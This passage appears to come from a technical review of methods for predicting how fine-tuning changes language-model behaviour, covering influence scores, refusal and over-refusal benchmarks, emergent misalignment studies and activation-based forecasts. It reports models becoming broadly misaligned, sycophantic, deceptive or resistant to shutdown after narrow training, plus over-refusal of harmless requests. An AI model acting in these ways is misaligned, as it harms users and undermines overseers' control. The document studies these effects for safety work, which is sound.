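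Deleting or doubling the examples had small and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights gave no more consistent results. Rewriting worked much better. In OLMo2-7B, aligned rewriting of the lowest-scoring examples raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 47 to 63 per cent, while rewriting random examples raised it to 50 per cent.

Luo and colleagues then used the Bayesian influence function to examine what the rewriting had changed. At checkpoints throughout the original training run, they sampled a local posterior with γ and nβ both set to 1,000. For each sample, they recorded the losses on the target questions and on the original and aligned replies to the selected prompts. At every stage of training, the loss on the aligned replies had a higher correlation with the target loss than the loss on the original replies did.

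The stronger coupling therefore matched the direction of retraining's effect. This is weak evidence for forecasting, because the aligned and target replies are all abstentions, and losses on such similar texts should vary together. Luo and colleagues did not calculate these correlations for opposed rewriting, and a correlation cannot predict the size of an effect. Their EK-FAC scores allow a slightly harder test. Aligned rewriting changed the scores of the lowest-scoring examples most, and rewriting those examples had the larger final effect on abstention in three of the four models. In the fourth, Gemma3-4B, rewriting the highest-scoring examples had the larger effect.

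Linear response covers the rewriting of a reply, since this amounts to removing one example and adding another. Luo and colleagues instead say an influence score cannot predict the effect of rewriting, because rewriting changes what the model learns from the example. To first order, the observable changes by −β times its covariance with the aligned loss minus the original loss, summed over the rewritten examples. The losses that Luo and colleagues recorded are enough to calculate this forecast, and comparing it with their retrained models would be an easy next step.

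The experiment was repeated for refusals of dangerous requests, with OLMo2-7B only. WJB-Harmful and HarmBench test whether the model refuses such requests, and XSTest is meant to detect refusals of harmless ones. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Change to the training data | Predicted effect on refusal | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
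| Highest-scoring examples doubled | Stronger | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Lowest-scoring examples doubled | Weaker | 0.784 | 0.863 | 0.544 |
| Highest-scoring examples deleted | Weaker | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Lowest-scoring examples deleted | Stronger | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Random examples deleted | – | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Highest-scoring examples rewritten as refusals | – | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
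| Random examples rewritten as refusals | – | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Highest-scoring examples rewritten as compliance | – | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |

On HarmBench, only one of the four reweighting predictions had the right sign. But deleting random examples changed both refusal scores by more than any of the four reweightings did, so the effects were probably too small to detect, and the table is poor evidence for or against the predictions. Noise may not be the whole explanation, because larger weights did not produce the predicted effects in the abstention experiments either.

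Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals halved the XSTest score. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal, but the score fell just as far when they rewrote the same examples as compliant answers, so it must also depend on something other than over-refusal. To forecast over-refusal, a company would need a cleaner measure, such as the share of harmless requests the model refuses.

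### Emergent misalignment

In the first known case of emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This kind of change is hard for any method to predict, because the training data and the affected replies may have almost no text in common.

Misalignment from fine-tuning is also difficult to measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that published rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds, and can reflect lost capability as well as misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways. A correct forecast of the overall rate could therefore still miss the behaviour that a company cares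 about.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The problem was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance.

This order of events contradicts the simplest linear forecast, in which the intended and unintended changes grow in proportion to each other during a very short run. A linear forecast for a longer run could still explain it if the misalignment depended mainly on flat directions, which take longer to settle, but nobody has tested this.

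Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Further training on good examples seemed to reverse it quickly, but most of that effect disappeared once they controlled for response length. They also found that the abrupt changes in weight updates that earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. Sudden transitions may therefore be less of a problem for forecasting than they first appeared.

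There is good evidence that the original model contains some information about where the misalignment will appear. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text, before any fine-tuning. They did this for the narrow training data and for 822 prompts from real chats. The closer a prompt's activations were to the average for the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's replies to it tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

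That figure overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer of the network for each combination. Distance failed to predict how the replies changed when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or added random tokens, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's replies did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it requires the training run that a forecast is supposed to replace.

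Distance also predicts only which prompts will be affected if a dataset causes misalignment, not whether it will cause any. That depends strongly on the dataset's format. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the prompts alone, before fine-tuning, could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to look for solutions with a similar or lower training loss but better behaviour elsewhere, and found no strong examples. This is mildly encouraging for a local forecast, because it would miss any other basin with different side effects.

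### Forecasts from activations

*From Data to Behavior* predicts how often a model will show a behaviour after fine-tuning. Its method averages the untuned model's activations over the training examples, adds a multiple of this average to the activations on each test prompt, and counts how often the model's replies show the behaviour. The method changes no weights and takes about a fifth of the GPU time of fine-tuning, which is far less than a fluctuation measurement would need.

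The main test used datasets that looked harmless but gave the model a preference for a particular animal, politician or place. The table shows the percentage of times Qwen3-14B named each one as its favourite.

| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

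The predictions are good for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and have the wrong sign for New York. For pandas in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted 23.2 per cent and the actual rate was 63.4 per cent. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are the best results over multipliers from 0 to 8, and a developer could not know in advance which multiplier was best.

The method also failed to rank datasets correctly by safety risk. Training on four datasets raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe replies from 40.75 per cent to between 41.85 and 47.85 per cent. The method correctly predicted a rise for each dataset, but it rated the two instruction datasets as riskier than the two code datasets, when the code datasets actually raised the rate more.

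In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on one value affects its adherence to others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's models should behave, and fine-tuned four base models on one value at a time, using two training methods. They then tested the models in scenarios where two values recommend different actions. To predict the results, they compared the base model's activations on replies that supported or opposed each value. The best of these comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with only 0.05 for comparisons of written descriptions of the values. They tested only rankings, so the results do not show whether the method can predict the size of an effect.

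Any similarity score is the same for values A and B in either order, but training on A can affect B differently from how training on B affects A. Liu and colleagues calculate that this mismatch limits the possible correlation to about 0.89. That limit implies that the two effects in a pair have a correlation of roughly 0.6.

Linear response predicts a similar symmetry for losses. To first order, adding a little of dataset A changes the loss on B by as much as adding the same amount of B changes the loss on A, because the covariance of two quantities does not depend on their order. The company could check this by briefly fine-tuning one copy of its model on each dataset, without posterior sampling. If the two effects differed greatly, the runs would be too long or too large for a linear forecast.

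### Forecasts from partial training

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) use one measured change in behaviour to predict another. They trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic (excessively agreeable) on one subject, and measured how often the models did the same on other subjects. They converted each rate with the *probit*, which expresses a percentage as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, the converted rates lay close to a straight line that was much the same across models and training settings. For example, if the line had a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84 per cent of the time would give unsafe advice on the second subject 50 per cent of the time.

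Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out when fitting the lines, then predicted that model's rates. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. There were clear exceptions, such as OLMo-3-7B, whose slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The method also requires the rate on the first subject after fine-tuning, so it cannot screen a dataset before any training.

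They found that training for longer or at a higher learning rate mostly moved a model along the same line, so a shorter run reduced the side effect mainly by weakening the behaviour on the original subject. This seems to conflict with the success of early stopping in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, although the two studies used different models and measures. Training only certain layers did change the line's slope. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 when they trained only the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained only the first three. A fluctuation forecast could try to predict this difference by letting only the chosen layers vary during sampling.

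Other methods predict how well a model will perform its intended task. *TuneAhead* (2026) does so from statistics of the dataset and short trial runs, and warns against using the predictions as a safety filter. Luo, Wang and Tang, who did not work on the rewriting study, divide the error of such predictions into a part that falls as the trial run gets longer and a part that no trial can remove. They used 1,500 runs at each trial length. For sentiment classification, a few steps revealed almost everything that a trial could. The uncertainty lasted much longer for arithmetic problems, and it stayed high for tasks with noisy labels. They did not study safety, so the company would have to test how soon a trial run reveals a change in refusals. A few short trials are a serious alternative to sampling a posterior because they would take less computation.

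### Language models as forecasters

A language model can also read a dataset and predict the side effects of fine-tuning on it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this with more than 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The forecasters had to predict whether fine-tuning would increase a behaviour significantly, and by more than harmless data usually would. The researchers measured each behaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions. The final test paired the five most capable models with datasets that the forecasters had not seen, and the behaviour increased in 22 per cent of these cases.

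Frontier models that simply gave a probability did badly. Their AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Chen and colleagues did better by combining four numbers in a logistic regression:

- how often the behaviour had risen in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards it, as judged by a language model;
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards any bad behaviour;
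- how often the model already shows it.

This forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.134. Always predicting the base rate of 22 per cent would give a Brier score of about 0.17. The regression relied almost entirely on the third number, so it mostly identifies datasets that are harmful in general and is less useful for predicting which behaviour will change.

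They also used the forecaster's judgements to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning on the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models tested, with one tie. But when an automated auditor held open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning, the advantage over no filtering was within the margin of error. A forecast can therefore do well on a convenient proxy, whether multiple-choice questions or a loss, and still be of little use in conversation.

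*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* provides a harder test. Its collection contains 6,575 datasets that each increase one of eight behaviours but are meant to look like ordinary training data. When 21 machine-learning researchers were tested on 64 of them, 63 per cent of their answers named a behaviour that the dataset caused. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent. However, 67 per cent of these datasets also made the model resist being shut down, so giving that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers did. When only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 57 per cent, against 12.5 per cent by chance.

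The researchers found the datasets by fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 72 per cent of them had the same effect on all five other models tested. Side effects therefore seem to depend largely on the data, which favours methods that analyse the data over those that measure a particular model. But among the datasets whose effects the language-model judges failed to predict, only 53 per cent had the same effect on all five models. Measuring the model could be most useful for these datasets.

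### What a fluctuation forecast would have to beat

Any method for deciding whether a dataset is safe to use should be compared with the forecaster of Chen and colleagues, which works without access to the model's weights and on unfamiliar models and datasets. The fairest comparison would be to add the fluctuation forecast to their regression as a fifth input. If the AUROC did not rise above 0.801, the company would have little reason to do the sampling. For predicting which prompts will be affected, the covariances would have to be more accurate than the distance between activations, which takes only one pass through each text.

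The collection of surprising datasets would be a good first test. Each dataset has only about 150 examples, and the model used to find them is small. Recording the losses on 200 datasets at 400 sampled settings would take 12 million evaluations. If the texts are of similar length, that is less than a tenth of the computation used for the reward-model study's evaluations. The test should include datasets whose effects the language-model judges missed, and repeat the fine-tuning, because some of the side effects did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same data again.

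A fluctuation forecast could give every training example a score, which rival methods mostly don't. *From Data to Behavior* leaves identifying individual examples to future work, and Chen and colleagues suggest ranking them with influence estimates. If safety fine-tuning seemed likely to cause over-refusal, the company could use the scores to look for the refusals responsible and rewrite or remove them. But Luo and colleagues found that deleting or doubling the examples with extreme scores had no reliable effect, so the company would have to show that acting on its scores works better than changing random examples.

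The second is an estimate of error that the company can calculate before training. *From Data to Behavior* predicted 83 per cent for New York City and gave no indication that the true figure might be 3.4. With a fluctuation forecast, the company can calculate the sampling error and a second-order term, and the latter can show that the data shift is too large for a linear estimate. Neither accounts for errors from the gap between loss and behaviour or from the choice of substitute for the original data. The company would have to measure those errors by comparing earlier forecasts with models it had fine-tuned.
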